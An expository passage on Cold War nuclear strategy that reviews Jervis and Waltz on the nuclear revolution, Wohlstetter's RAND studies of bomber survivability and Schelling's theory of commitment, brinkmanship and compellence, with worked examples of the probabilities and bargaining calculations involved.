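d'Ambruoso (2021), in *Long Live the (Nuclear) Revolution*, adds that Jervis also relied on the psychological advantage of whoever defends the status quo, which means that starting a crisis should seldom pay. Here Jervis went further than Brodie, who had warned in 1946 that the bomb might deter attacks on great powers without preventing the crises from which wars grow.

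Kenneth Waltz, who explained world politics mainly by the distribution of power among states, reached similar conclusions. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, Waltz (1981) contrasts the caution of Kennedy and Khrushchev over Cuba with the Crimean War, which Britain and France entered carelessly because they expected to win easily. He also thought nuclear weapons removed a common motive for conquest, since a state that can retaliate does not need more territory to protect itself. Nuclear weapons also made arms races less important, he argued. When Britain launched the battleship *Dreadnought* in 1906, older battleships became obsolete because they might have to fight it. Missiles do not fight other missiles, so improving one side's missiles does not make the other side's less useful.

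Waltz therefore argues, in The National Interest's *Is Nuclear Zero the Best Option?*, that states could cut their arsenals to very small numbers without changing their military relations, as long as each could still retaliate after a first strike. According to *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, a critical account in the same magazine, he thought even a low probability of a devastating reply would deter.

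Small forces leave less room for error. If 100 surviving warheads are enough to destroy an attacker's society, the attacker has to eliminate more than 99% of a force of 10,000, but only just over half of a force of 200. Waltz answered that bombs are small enough to hide and that far fewer than 100 would deter. Jervis accepted much of this but doubted that nuclear weapons would bring the same stability to every pair of rivals, because a government that finds its situation intolerable may take enormous risks.

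The two men's claims can be set out as predictions about states that can all retaliate after a first strike.

| Prediction | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|
| The major powers do not fight one another | A large war between two of them |
| Crises are rare | Frequent crises after both sides have secure forces |
| Neither side presses an advantage to the limit | Leaders who refuse all concessions and accept a high risk of war |
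| The status quo is fairly easy to maintain | Challengers who regularly take what a nuclear rival is defending |
| Outcomes do not closely follow the nuclear or conventional balance | The better-armed side usually getting its way |
| Small arsenals deter as well as large ones (Waltz) | More attacks on states with small secure arsenals than on similar states with large ones |

How well the theory's predictions hold up depends heavily on the date from which they apply. Jervis seems to have dated a secure Soviet force from somewhere between 1962 and 1972, which puts the Berlin crises, and perhaps the Cuban one, outside the theory. He could then point out in 1988 that the superpowers had gone more than 25 years without a severe crisis, unless one counted 1973. This supports the theory, but the support would be stronger if someone had fixed the date before knowing when the crises stopped.

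### Why did states keep competing?

If the theory is right, a state that can retaliate after any attack has little reason to build thousands more warheads or to aim them at enemy missiles. Yet the United States and the Soviet Union each deployed roughly 10,000 strategic warheads. In Gavin's *Book Review Roundtable* on Jervis's book, the political scientist Nina Tannenwald lists other facts that fit the theory poorly. President Nixon believed in the advantages of nuclear superiority, President Reagan pursued missile defenses, and President George W. Bush left the treaty that limited them. Nuclear states also kept large conventional forces, as if they did not trust their nuclear weapons to protect them.

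Jervis knew most of this history and replied that the leaders had misunderstood their situation. They were applying pre-nuclear ideas to nuclear weapons, which he called "conventionalization". Destroying as much of the enemy's force as possible makes sense when it protects one's own country, but not when the enemy's surviving weapons can still destroy that country. He added that such mistakes can sustain themselves. If American officials believe that larger numbers impress Soviet leaders, they have a reason to build more weapons even if they see no military use for them.

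The reply is plausible, but it makes Jervis's claims about what leaders will do depend on how well those leaders understand their position. His claims about what they ought to do are unaffected. Among his predictions, those of peace and caution are weakened least, since leaders can fear nuclear war without accepting any theory about it. The idea that superiority has little value is weakened more, because a government that believes in superiority may act more boldly when it has it, or give way when it does not.

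In the same roundtable, Austin Long, a nuclear policy adviser to the US Joint Staff, argues instead that some leaders competed because they doubted that their forces would survive. In the 1980s, a Soviet defence ministry adviser calculated that the country's land-based missiles could hit only 80 targets in retaliation, while planners wanted 200. For Jervis, the threat of losing 80 targets would probably have been enough to deter an attack, but Soviet officials who accepted the figure had a reason to keep building weapons that didn't depend on outdated ideas.

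## Wohlstetter: deterrence depends on forces that survive attack

Brodie wrote in 1946 that the United States' first task was to guarantee that it could retaliate. Albert Wohlstetter spent much of the 1950s calculating whether it could, and concluded that a well-planned Soviet attack would probably destroy most American bombers before they took off. This work began in 1951, when the Air Force asked RAND for advice on basing its bombers. His team concentrated on the force planned for 1956 to 1961.

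### The basing study

Most of that force would be B-47s, medium bombers that could reach a target about 1,750 nautical miles away and return without refuelling. The main Soviet industrial targets were at least 3,300 nautical miles from the nearest American base. The Air Force therefore planned to move nearly all its combat-ready medium bombers overseas once a war began and to fly repeated raids from airfields in Britain, Morocco and elsewhere.

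In *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases*, known as R-266, Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues (1954) compared four ways of operating the same aircraft. They estimated how much it would cost under each to destroy a set of Soviet industrial targets while Soviet bombers were attacking the American bases.

| Wartime base | Result |
|---|---|
| Overseas, close to the Soviet Union | Short flights, but costs climb steeply if the Soviet Union uses more bombs against the bases |
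| Overseas, farther back | The worst of the four, with long flights and bases that are still exposed |
| United States, refuelling only in the air | Fewer losses on the ground, but a campaign costs 3.2 times as much as with refuelling on the ground |
| United States, landing briefly overseas to refuel | The cheapest, and the least sensitive to the size of the Soviet attack |

A Soviet attack with 120 atomic bombs on the bases in the United States could destroy 75% to 85% of the medium bombers there if they had too little warning to leave, but less than 20% if they had adequate warning. Bombers overseas could seldom expect adequate warning, partly because five-sixths of the planned bases there were within 100 miles of the sea, where radar coverage was poor.

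The team recommended keeping the bombers in the United States and using overseas airfields only for refuelling. Bombers would land at irregular times and spend two or three hours at a base near Soviet territory. There would be more bases than the traffic needed, so a Soviet bomb would probably hit an airfield with no bombers on it. Refuelling bases were also fairly cheap. Each added about 15% to the three-year cost of a wing of B-47s, while operating a wing from a main base overseas added more than 50%.

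General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, asked RAND in 1952 to speed up the work, and the analysts briefed officers throughout the Air Staff. But they acknowledged in their report that Air Force plans were already moving towards refuelling bases, and that the heavy bombers already used overseas fields in much this way. RAND did not think of the change alone, but it probably hastened it and gave the Air Force better reasons for it.

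R-266 judged bases by how cheaply they let the Air Force win a bombing campaign and hardly considered deterrence. But its finding that few aircraft might survive a surprise attack gave the analysts reason to ask whether the threat of retaliation was real.

### Fifty measures to protect the bombers

Wohlstetter took up that question with two of his co-authors, Fred Hoffman and Henry Rowen, in a 1956 RAND study called *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's*, known as R-290. With a team that included engineers, meteorologists and Air Force officers, they mapped possible Soviet attacks and checked the winds, fuel, navigation and radar coverage along each route.

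In one scenario set in 1956, 148 Soviet bombers approach at night at about 1,000 feet, along routes that avoid most of the radar. About two-thirds of them are Tu-4s, copies of the American B-29 of the Second World War. After allowing for breakdowns, errors and losses, the team expected 102 bombs to explode on their targets and destroy 95% of the American aircraft. In a smaller raid, 56 bombers, most flying singly, destroy or damage 86% of the bombers of Strategic Air Command (SAC), which was responsible for the Air Force's long-range bombing.

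Four hours' warning of the larger raid would save most of the aircraft, but at most 12% would take off ready for combat. The rest would land at other airfields without the crews, fuel or bombs they needed, and a second wave of 100 bombers could attack them there.

The report recommended some fifty measures, at a total cost of about 5% of planned spending on SAC and its defence. They were meant to force the Soviet Union to send larger and more visible raids, improve the warning, get the bombers away faster and help them regroup afterwards. One of the cheapest, at about $3 million, was an alarm that would alert every base as soon as a bomb exploded at any of them. RAND insisted that no single measure would be enough. The Air Force planned to spread its bombers from 29 bases to 55, but even 330 would not have protected them, because an extra bomb would cost the Soviet Union less than an extra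 base would cost the United States.

### Bases, shelters and accuracy

A simple example shows why concentrating bombers is so dangerous. Suppose a country keeps 500 bombers on 50 bases, ten to a base, and the enemy fires three weapons at each base. Each weapon has a 0.5 chance of destroying everything there. The chance that a base survives all three is $0.5^3 = 0.125$, so on average the attack leaves

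$$500 \times 0.125 = 62.5 \text{ bombers.}$$

Suppose instead that each bomber has its own shelter, far enough from the others that one weapon can destroy only one bomber. The same 150 weapons, fired at 150 different shelters with the same 0.5 chance of success, destroy 75 bombers and leave 425. To leave only about 62 again, the attacker would have to fire three weapons at every shelter, or 1,500 in all.

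Shelters also make each shot less likely to succeed. Wohlstetter and Hoffman (1954), in *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960*, used a standard formula for the chance that a weapon destroys a small target:

$$P = 1 - \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{(R/C)^2}$$

Here $R$ is the distance at which the explosion destroys the target, and $C$ is the radius of the circle around the aiming point within which half the shots land. They expected early Soviet missiles to be inaccurate, with $C$ around three nautical miles, or 18,200 feet. A half-megaton warhead would wreck an unprotected bomber 17,400 feet away, which gives $P$ of about 0.47. A shelter that could withstand 55 pounds per square inch cut $R$ to 3,600 feet and $P$ to less than 0.03. For a shelter so strong that only the crater or its rim could destroy it, $R$ was about 600 feet and $P$ less than 0.001.

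Wohlstetter and Hoffman calculated that about 150 missiles could destroy more than 80% of SAC's bombers if the aircraft had no shelters. About 300 missiles fired together would destroy 30% of the medium bombers in 55-pound shelters and only 2% in the strongest kind. But these results depended heavily on the missiles being inaccurate. If half of them landed within 3,600 feet of the aiming point, $P$ against the weaker shelter would rise back to 0.5. They already doubted that shelters would be enough against manned bombers, which could drop much larger bombs far more accurately.

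The Air Force adopted measures to improve warning and readiness more readily than it adopted shelters. According to Vick and Ashby's *Winning the Battle of the Airfields*, it settled on early-warning radar, fighters, dispersal and keeping part of the bomber force on ground alert. A memorandum signed by General Curtis LeMay (1959), in *Vulnerability of SAC Bombers in Early 1960's*, put the cost of strong shelters and emergency take-off strips for 420 B-52s at $1.45 billion, or about $3.5 million per bomber. Wohlstetter and Hoffman had estimated $567,000 for one of their weaker shelters. An attached comparison called further dispersal a stopgap and a losing race, which was RAND's view too. The memorandum also asked the briefers to explain the phrase "microscopic dispersal" or drop it. The phrase closely resembles Wohlstetter and Hoffman's term for protection within a single base, so RAND's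 ideas had evidently reached the Air Force's senior officers, though not always clearly.

### "The Delicate Balance of Terror"

These reports were secret, but in 1958 Wohlstetter made the argument publicly in "The Delicate Balance of Terror". He disputed the common belief that war had become nearly impossible because both sides had hydrogen bombs. He thought people who believed this were counting the weapons that existed before an attack, although only those that survived it could retaliate. They also assumed that Soviet bombers would come straight over the Arctic and through the American radar line. He called such assumptions "Western-preferred-Soviet strategies".

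The journalist Richard Rovere had written that even if the Soviet Union had 10,000 missiles with warheads and the United States had only ten old bombers with ten hydrogen bombs, only a madman would attack. Wohlstetter replied that the ten bombers would almost certainly never take off. Even if they were kept at ten separate sites, in shelters strong enough to survive anywhere outside the crater of an explosion, he put a bomber's chance of surviving at about one in a million.

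He did not show his working, but the figure is easy to derive. Ten thousand missiles allow 1,000 for each bomber. If each missile has only a 1.4% chance of destroying its target, the chance that all 1,000 fail is $0.986^{1000}$, or roughly one in a million. But the result depends on the huge Soviet arsenal Rovere assumed. With 1,000 missiles in total and the same 1.4%, each bomber would have about a one-in-four chance of surviving, so two or three of the ten probably would.

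Surviving was only one of six hurdles that Wohlstetter said a retaliating force must clear:

1. It has to operate in peacetime for years, at a cost the country can afford and without accidents or false alarms. Many people believed that a third of SAC's bombers were always in the air and ready to fight. In fact they averaged 31 hours of flying a month in 1956, about 4% of the time, and some of those flights carried no bombs.
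2. It has to survive the attack. Bombers on alert far inside the radar net could escape other bombers, but had much less chance against intercontinental missiles and almost none against missiles fired from submarines nearby.
3. Its leaders have to decide to retaliate and get the order through. This was a serious problem for submarines and airborne bombers, because an enemy could jam long-distance radio or destroy the communication centres.
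4. It has to reach enemy territory with enough fuel. Until the mid-1960s most American bombers would need tankers or overseas airfields to do this.
5. It has to get past fighters and anti-aircraft missiles. The new Polaris and Minuteman missiles were small, which made them easier to hide or move but left little room for decoys and jammers.
6. It has to destroy the target even if the enemy has built shelters. Five half-megaton weapons might kill half the people in an unprotected city of 900,000. If the people had strong shelters, the same result would take about 60 weapons, and if they were deep in rock it could take more than 1,000.

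A weapon that clears one hurdle can still fail at another. If it has an 80% chance of clearing each of the last five, and the chances are independent, its chance of clearing all five is $0.8^5$, or about 33%. Money spent on clearing one hurdle also leaves fewer weapons for the others.

The last hurdle mattered less than Wohlstetter's figures suggest, because the Soviet Union never put most of its city population in strong shelters. The third, the decision to retaliate, has remained more relevant. The Air Force could send bombers towards their targets on an uncertain warning and call them back, but nobody could reliably recall a missile. Wohlstetter therefore expected leaders to take longer to decide to fire missiles, and perhaps not to fire them at all.

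Major General Dale Smith, who commanded an air division on Okinawa, thought overseas missiles could overcome this difficulty. If Soviet missiles were already on their way to California, he argued, the Americans could destroy the launchers aimed at Okinawa before they fired. Wohlstetter (1960), in *On the Value of Overseas Bases*, calculated that a missile fired from Vladivostok would reach San Francisco in 24 minutes and that a radar in Alaska would detect it after 11. To hit Okinawa at the same moment, the Soviet Union would launch a second missile three minutes after the radar detected the first. In those three minutes the Americans would have to identify the attack, decide to start a world war, send the order, launch, and hit Vladivostok. He concluded that a retaliatory force must not depend mainly on warning.

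### Was the Soviet Union that bold, or that strong?

P. M. S. Blackett, whose 1956 book Wohlstetter had criticised, charged in 1961 that Wohlstetter assumed an implausibly bold Soviet Union. RAND's calculations had shown that an attack might succeed, but Soviet leaders would have had to risk their country on a plan that nobody could rehearse. If the calculations were wrong and even a few dozen American bombers got through with hydrogen bombs, the Soviet Union could lose its largest cities.

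In 1956 RAND wrote that an attack did not seem imminent, and that intentions were a separate matter from capabilities. Two years later Wohlstetter wrote that deterrence was "a matter of comparative risks". Soviet leaders might attack if they thought waiting would bring something worse, such as defeat in a smaller war, a revolt spreading from Eastern Europe or an American first strike. He added that the Soviet Union had recovered well from more than 20 million deaths in the Second World War. In *Objectives of the United States Military Posture*, Wohlstetter and Rowen (1959) concluded that threatening ten million Soviet deaths would not be enough in every crisis, and wanted a force that could threaten many times that number.

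RAND's best historical example was Pearl Harbor. At a US Army staff conference on 26 November 1941, officers judged that an attack was too risky for Japan. Japanese planners had been debating whether their odds were 60–40 or 40–60, and although most thought they were 40–60, Japan attacked.

Pearl Harbor shows that a government can attack against poor odds when it dislikes its other choices, but not that it would risk losing its main cities within a day. The comparison with Soviet losses in the Second World War is weaker still, because Soviet leaders did not choose those losses, which came over four years of fighting after Germany invaded. Blackett seems to have had the stronger argument about how likely an attack was. But Wohlstetter had a good case that the United States should not rely on Soviet caution when it could protect its bombers for about 5% more.

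The evidence about Soviet forces was more damaging. R-290 had described a hypothetical Soviet attack in 1961 with 250 intercontinental missiles, and American politicians had warned in the late 1950s of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. In September 1961 American intelligence agencies, helped by satellite photographs, estimated that the Soviet Union had 10 to 25 launchers for such missiles. Later evidence suggests that only about four were in service. In the example of 500 bombers on 50 bases, an attack with four weapons instead of 150 would destroy 20 bombers on average.

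Wohlstetter's reasoning did not depend on a missile gap. He had always argued that comparing the two sides' totals was a mistake, and R-290 estimated that just 12 Soviet bombers could destroy 120 American missiles standing unprotected in three clusters. The Air Force also had to plan years ahead, before it could know what the Soviet Union would build. These are good reasons for the protective measures, but they give little support to the claim that the balance was delicate around 1960, since that depended on the attack the Soviet Union could actually make. In 1961 the Soviet missile force was more exposed than the American one.

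### Silos and submarines

By 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles in separate underground silos and 41 submarines carrying Polaris missiles. Separate silos protected missiles on the same principle as separate shelters. An attacker with one warhead on each missile and a 0.5 chance of destroying each silo would use 1,000 missiles to destroy 500, leaving it with a worse balance of missiles than before. The defender's advantage shrank in the 1970s, when both sides put several accurate warheads on one missile. A missile with ten warheads, each with the same 0.5 chance of success, could destroy five silos on average.

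Greater accuracy was little use against submarines at sea. Wohlstetter and Rowen called Polaris extremely promising but did not think that movement alone would protect the submarines. An enemy might track a submarine, or find it when it fired its first missile and sink it before it fired the rest. They were more concerned about command, and wanted protected headquarters and communications that could work for days under attack. They also suggested locks that would keep a weapon from being used until a responsible commander sent a code.

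Silos and submarines made retaliation much more certain than Wohlstetter had expected. By the late 1960s, each superpower had forces that the other could not expect to destroy, although he had warned in 1958 that keeping a second-strike capability then would mean "running a hard course". They achieved this by paying to hide, harden and disperse their weapons, as he had urged, rather than by relying on hydrogen bombs to deter automatically. This protection is not permanent, since better sensors may make submarines and mobile missiles easier to find.

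### Bombers in the open, 2025

Bombers on airfields remain easy targets. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service attacked several Russian bomber bases with small drones that it had smuggled into Russia on lorries. The drones took off from the lorries near the airfields. One of the bases, Belaya in Siberia, is more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine.

Ukraine said it had used 117 drones and hit 41 aircraft, but American officials estimated that the drones had hit up to 20 and destroyed about ten. Analysts using satellite images counted roughly a dozen destroyed or badly damaged. Most were Tu-95 and Tu-22M bombers, which Russia no longer builds.

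In the 1950s RAND recommended keeping bombers far from the enemy's border, largely to gain warning time. Distance did not give the aircraft at Belaya that warning, because the drones took off just outside the base. Simple concrete shelters might have saved many of the aircraft, since each drone carried only a small explosive charge. Russia could still retaliate against a nuclear attack with its submarines and its silo-based and mobile missiles, so the raid damaged its bomber fleet far more than its nuclear deterrent.

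## Schelling: threats, commitment and the shared risk of disaster

Silos and submarines protected American weapons, but they did not make the threat to fire them over West Berlin more believable. A president who had just lost the city would gain nothing by provoking a Soviet strike on New York, and Soviet leaders could see that too.

Thomas Schelling, an economist who had worked on the Marshall Plan and on trade negotiations, saw that a bargainer can often do better by giving up some freedom of choice. He explained why in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), which became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), and applied the idea to military threats at greater length in *Arms and Influence*.

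### Giving up choices

Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to get it for $16,000. The seller knows this and holds out for more. The buyer then makes a binding bet with a third person, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in all, which is more than the house is worth to him. By making his own position worse, the buyer has left the seller to choose between taking $16,000 and losing the sale.

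Schelling called such a step a commitment. It works only if the other side knows about it and cannot undo it, for instance by paying the third person to cancel the bet. It also fails badly if both sides commit themselves at once. If the seller has already made a similar bet on $19,000, there is no sale. In a nuclear crisis, the same deadlock could mean war.

Governments can commit themselves in several ways. A Norwegian directive of 1949 required officers to mobilise after an armed attack even without a government order, and to treat any order to stop as false. Chiang Kai-shek, the Nationalist leader on Taiwan, moved many of his best troops to Quemoy, a small island just off the Chinese mainland. Because the troops could hardly escape under fire, the move committed him to defending the island. It more or less committed the United States as well, although Schelling thought Washington might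 have preferred the island to fall in 1949.

A government can also make a suicidal threat believable by seeming reckless. In 1959 Khrushchev told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that if the West sent tanks to Berlin, Soviet rockets would fly automatically, and his colleagues repeated "automatically" in chorus. Schelling granted that such displays might work, but he thought a government spending $50 billion a year on defence should have something better to rely on than guesses about its president's temper.

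### The garrison in Berlin

About 12,000 Allied troops, some 7,000 of them American, were stationed in West Berlin, deep inside East Germany. They could not have held the city, but as Schelling put it, they could die in a way that would make it very hard for the American government to let the matter drop. The troops were a tripwire, and they left Soviet leaders to decide whether to start a fight that Washington could not easily stay out of.

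The tripwire protected only what it clearly covered. The Western powers had rights in all of Berlin, but when East Germany built the Wall in 1961, they could and did interpret those rights as not requiring them to knock it down. Schelling called this kind of erosion "salami tactics" and compared it to a child who has been told not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with his feet in, then stands up, then wades a little, and no single step seems worth an argument.

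A bigger gap in the argument is that the deaths of 7,000 soldiers would make an American president want to respond but would not make nuclear war any less suicidal. He could still send more troops, blockade a port or ask for a ceasefire. Schelling doubted that any democratic government could convincingly bind itself to blow up the world.

### The threat that leaves something to chance

Schelling's solution was to threaten a risk of nuclear war instead of the war itself. If two people are in a rowing boat and one says, "Row, or I'll tip the boat over and drown us both", the other will not believe it. But if the first starts rocking the boat, the other has a reason to row, because the boat may capsize even if neither wants it to. Schelling called this a "threat that leaves something to chance". It can be credible where an ordinary threat is not, because nobody has to choose suicide to carry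 it out.

Brinkmanship is the deliberate use of such a risk. Schelling described the brink as "a curved slope that one can stand on with some risk of slipping", where the risk grows unevenly as one moves down. He objected to the usual picture of two men at the edge of a cliff, where each can see exactly where the ground stops and choose whether to jump.

This changed the purpose of limited war. Schelling thought NATO's troops in Europe could deter a Soviet attack even if they were likely to lose, because any fighting between the superpowers might get out of hand. On the usual view, the troops were useful if they could stop a Soviet advance or if their defeat would set off an all-out response. Threatening a risk of war, rather than certain war, also leaves room for mistakes. If the enemy goes ahead anyway, a government that has threatened certain war has to start it or back down, while one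 that has threatened a one-in-twenty chance of war can carry out the threat and will probably still avoid war.

Schelling thought a crisis could turn into nuclear war through false alarms, misread intentions, local commanders acting on delegated authority, and leaders making hurried decisions with poor information. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960), he argued that accidents cause wars only if they lead somebody to decide on one. He therefore wanted forces that could survive an attack, so that leaders would have time to check what had happened. But this also weakens threats that depend on the risk of unintended war. The more time and control leaders have, the less likely a clash in Berlin is to turn into nuclear war by mistake, and the further a government has to go to create a risk that frightens anyone. Schelling wanted both safe forces and risks that a government could use as threats,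 but he never said how much of one it should give up for the other.

### How much risk is worth running

Suppose a state in a crisis can concede or stand firm. If it stands firm, there is a probability $r$ of disaster, and otherwise the opponent gives way. Let $W$ be the value of winning, $C$ the value of conceding and $D$ the value of disaster. Standing firm is worthwhile when

$$(1-r)W + rD > C, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad r < \frac{W-C}{W-D}.$$

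Suppose a state that stands firm will either win or suffer disaster. If it values winning at 10, conceding at 0 and disaster at −100, it does better to stand firm than to concede only when the chance of disaster is below 10/110, or about 9%. If it values winning at 30, the limit rises to 30/130, or about 23%.

| Winning | Conceding | Disaster | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | −100 | 9% |
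| 30 | 0 | −100 | 23% |
| 10 | −20 | −100 | 27% |
| 10 | 0 | −80 | 11% |

A state with a limit of 9% should give way to one with a limit of 23%, and if both know the limits, it should do so before any risk has built up. Neither limit depends on who has more missiles, as long as both sides can inflict the disaster. The state in the third row is the most stubborn of the four because it would lose something it already has, such as an ally, by conceding. The state in the last row has enough extra weapons or shelters to cut its losses by a fifth, but this raises its limit only from 9% to 11%. To match the second state's 23%, it would have to cut its losses by two-thirds.

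The limit applies only to future risk, so a slow crisis is more dangerous than the table suggests. Suppose each round of a crisis carries a 5% risk, and the state with the 9% limit expects its opponent to give way after the next one. Running that round is worthwhile. If the opponent holds on, the state faces the same choice again, and the risk it has already survived no longer counts. After five rounds it will have run a total risk of about 23%, which it would have refused at the start. Surviving a round also proves very little. Schelling compared it to surviving a single turn of Russian roulette, which gives the player no reason to think the game is safe.

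The model has a serious weakness as an explanation of real crises, because nobody can observe $W$. If researchers assume that whichever side backed down cared less, the theory can never be wrong. A proper test needs evidence of the stakes from before the crisis ended, such as how close the territory was to each side or what each government had promised.

### When neither side knows the other's limit

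If both sides knew each other's limits, the weaker one would concede at once and neither would approach the brink. Crises that last must therefore involve some uncertainty. The political scientist Robert Powell, in *Crisis Bargaining, Escalation, and MAD*, modelled such crises as a game in which states take turns to escalate or give way without fully knowing each other's resolve. *Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information* (Powell 1988) extended the game to crises in which both sides are unsure. Powell found that the more resolute state may lose, contrary to what many earlier writers had assumed, and that a state can even become less likely to win as its resolve increases.

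A much simpler calculation than Powell's shows how the more resolute side can lose. A state is considering one escalation that carries a 5% risk of disaster, and it will back down if the opponent does not yield. If disaster is valued at −100, backing down at 0 and winning at $W$, escalating is worth $0.95qW - 5$, where $q$ is the probability that the opponent yields. A state that values winning at 10 will escalate only if it puts $q$ above about 53%, while one that values it at 30 needs only about 18%. Suppose these two states face each other. If the more resolute state wrongly believes that its opponent is very unlikely to yield and puts $q$ at 10%, it concedes. If the less resolute state thinks its opponent is probably bluffing and puts $q$ at 60%, it escalates and wins, although it has much less at stake.

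Powell also found that reducing misperception can make a crisis less stable. The same numbers illustrate one way this could happen. A state that values winning at 10 and puts $q$ at 40% will leave its rival alone. If better intelligence correctly raises its estimate to 70%, it will start a confrontation, with a 30% chance that the rival will not yield.

These models left out military strength, largely by assumption. Powell (2015), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power*, added a choice about how much force to use. More force improves the chance of winning locally but increases the risk of nuclear war, and a challenger uses less of it when the defender is more likely to be the resolute side. *Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance*, a more recent model of inadvertent escalation, finds that allowing for this danger may require a state to spend more or less on conventional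 forces. So the balance of forces can matter in a crisis even if neither side can win a nuclear war, partly by affecting the risks that each side is willing to create.

### Finding a place to stop

Two governments in an escalating crisis both want a place to stop, but they may be unable to negotiate or to trust each other's statements. Schelling thought they could still coordinate if one outcome stood out. He called such an outcome a focal point and tested the idea on people he knew and their acquaintances, using puzzles in which two players had to match their answers without talking.

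In one puzzle, two people had to divide $100 and would get nothing if their claims added up to more. Of 40 people, 36 asked for $50. In another, each player commanded troops on a map and had to draw a line for them to occupy. If the two lines overlapped or left a large gap, there would be a clash. The map had several roads but only one river, and 14 of the 22 players on one side and 14 of the 23 on the other drew their lines exactly along it. The river was the one line that each player could expect the other to choose, even though it did not divide the land fairly.

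Schelling thought wars stay limited when both sides recognize and respect the same boundaries. Rivers, old borders and the line between nuclear and conventional weapons are easier to respect than a cap of, say, twenty small nuclear weapons, because each side can see when the other has crossed them. In his 2008 preface to *Arms and Influence* (1966), he called the habit of not using nuclear weapons an asset to treasure.

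The puzzles were informal, and the players had a lot in common, which may not be true of two enemies. In the autumn of 1950, China tried to warn the United States that it would fight if American troops occupied all of North Korea. The Yalu River on the Chinese border was an obvious place to stop, but China wanted the Americans to stop well short of it. The Americans did not understand the warning or did not believe it, and pushed north until Chinese armies attacked them.

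### Why compellence is harder

In deterrence, the status quo is usually the focal point. A compellent threat has no built-in focal point, and the state making it also has to move first and set a deadline. In her introduction to the 2020 edition of *Arms and Influence*, the political scientist Anne-Marie Slaughter uses this to explain why American naval patrols have not made China stop building islands in the South China Sea. The patrols can go on forever, so China has no deadline for responding.

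Giving in to a compellent threat is also more humiliating. A government that has been deterred can say it never meant to attack, and nobody can prove otherwise. But one that withdraws its missiles after an ultimatum, as the Soviet Union did from Cuba in 1962, has visibly backed down. It may also worry that the next demand will be larger. Schelling therefore thought the promise to stop once the other side complied had to be as believable as the threat. *Credible Commitments*, a set of lecture notes, suggests that rewards usually work better than threats for making a state do something.

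Compellent threats can also fail because of how much the state making them chooses to demand. *A Bargaining Theory*, which models that choice, finds that stronger states make riskier demands and so fail more often. If a powerful state asks for a province and is refused while a weaker one asks for a fishing licence and gets it, their success rates are a poor measure of whose threats are more frightening. Any simple count of successes, including the data on threats by nuclear states, therefore needs to be read with caution.

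### Does a state have to fight for its reputation?

Schelling believed that American commitments depended on one another. If the United States gave up Quemoy or Berlin under pressure, Soviet leaders would stop believing its promises elsewhere, so it had to defend places that were worth little in themselves. As an extreme example, he argued that a government that let the Soviet Union have California could hardly persuade anyone that it would fight for Texas.

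In the brinkmanship model, reputation raises the value of winning, usually for both sides. If two states are quarrelling over an island worth 10, and each thinks its reputation adds another 20, each will accept a 23% risk of disaster instead of 9%. The crisis becomes more dangerous without giving either state an advantage.

Daryl Press, a political scientist, argued in *Calculating Credibility* (2005) that leaders judge a threat by whether the opponent has the power to carry it out and enough at stake to want to, and pay little attention to the opponent's past behaviour. He used government records to study what German leaders thought of Britain and France before the Second World War, and what American and British leaders thought of the Soviet Union during the Berlin and Cuban crises. Khrushchev demanded in November 1958 that the Western powers leave Berlin within six months, let the deadline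 pass, set another in 1961 and dropped that too. Press found that backing down did not destroy Khrushchev's credibility. Western officials went on taking his threats seriously, and if anything more so, because Soviet military power was growing.

Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo reached a different conclusion in *Revisiting Reputation* (2015). They pointed out that a reputation should matter most before a crisis begins, because it affects which states others choose to challenge. In the crises Press studied in the archives, the challenger had already taken the defender's record into account. Using statistics covering many countries and years, Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo found that states that had backed down were more likely to face new challenges.

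The two findings are compatible. Leaders may pick their targets partly by reputation and then, once in a crisis, concentrate on missiles and troops. Press's evidence comes from a few crises among great powers, in which officials had plenty of other information about their opponents. The statistical evidence is broader, but it cannot fully rule out that states that back down are weak in some unmeasured way, and that this weakness, rather than their reputation, attracts the next challenger.

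On balance, reputation probably matters for general deterrence, but it doesn't follow that a state must fight over small things. Suppose a state could keep an island worth 2 by fighting a war that would bring it losses of 20. The war is worthwhile only if it prevents losses of at least 18 elsewhere. If fighting would lower the chance of a later challenge by 20 percentage points, and that challenge would bring losses of 50, it prevents expected losses of 10, so the state should let the island go. Schelling warned against making promises about every small piece of territory, since a government can convincingly care about only so many of them.

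### Bombing North Vietnam

In Vietnam, American officials put a very high value on their country's reputation. In March 1965 John McNaughton, an assistant secretary of defense and a friend of Schelling's, wrote that 70% of the American aim there was to avoid a humiliating defeat that would damage the country's reputation as a guarantor. That month the United States began Rolling Thunder, a bombing campaign that increased in steps. The aim was to hurt North Vietnam, and threaten it with more pain, until it stopped supporting the insurgency in the South.

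The plan resembles Schelling's ideas, and Kaplan writes that President Johnson and McNamara adopted his concept when they sought to put pressure on North Vietnam in early 1964. Military Strategy Magazine's *On Schelling and the Fallacy of Positive Doctrines* says he advised McNaughton on the war, including the bombing, though how much he contributed is unclear. The blog Lawyers, Guns & Money (2005) argues that critics have exaggerated his part. Gradual pressure also appealed to Johnson for reasons unrelated to bargaining theory, such as his fear of bringing China into the war.

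Schelling doubted the bombing campaign against North Vietnam from the start. Kaplan recounts that McNaughton asked him what the United States could demand that North Vietnam could do, that Americans could check, and that the North could not simply undo once the bombing stopped. They talked for more than an hour and did not find an answer. In *Arms and Influence* Schelling wrote that a six-week bombing campaign could not sensibly end on condition that the insurgents stayed quiet for six months. He added that Washington, and even the North itself, might not know how much control the North had over the insurgents. Being bombed also made it more embarrassing for the North to comply.

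Rolling Thunder lasted until the autumn of 1968, and North Vietnam sent more men and supplies south while it went on. The North had little industry to lose, the insurgents needed few supplies, and the North's leaders wanted to unify the country far more than the Americans wanted to prevent it. This fits Schelling's theory quite well, since the side with more at stake held out longer. But the theory gave officials no way to measure in advance how much pain North Vietnam would accept, and they guessed far too low. Schelling broke with the government in 1970, when American troops invaded Cambodia.

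## Kahn: planning to limit, fight and survive a nuclear war

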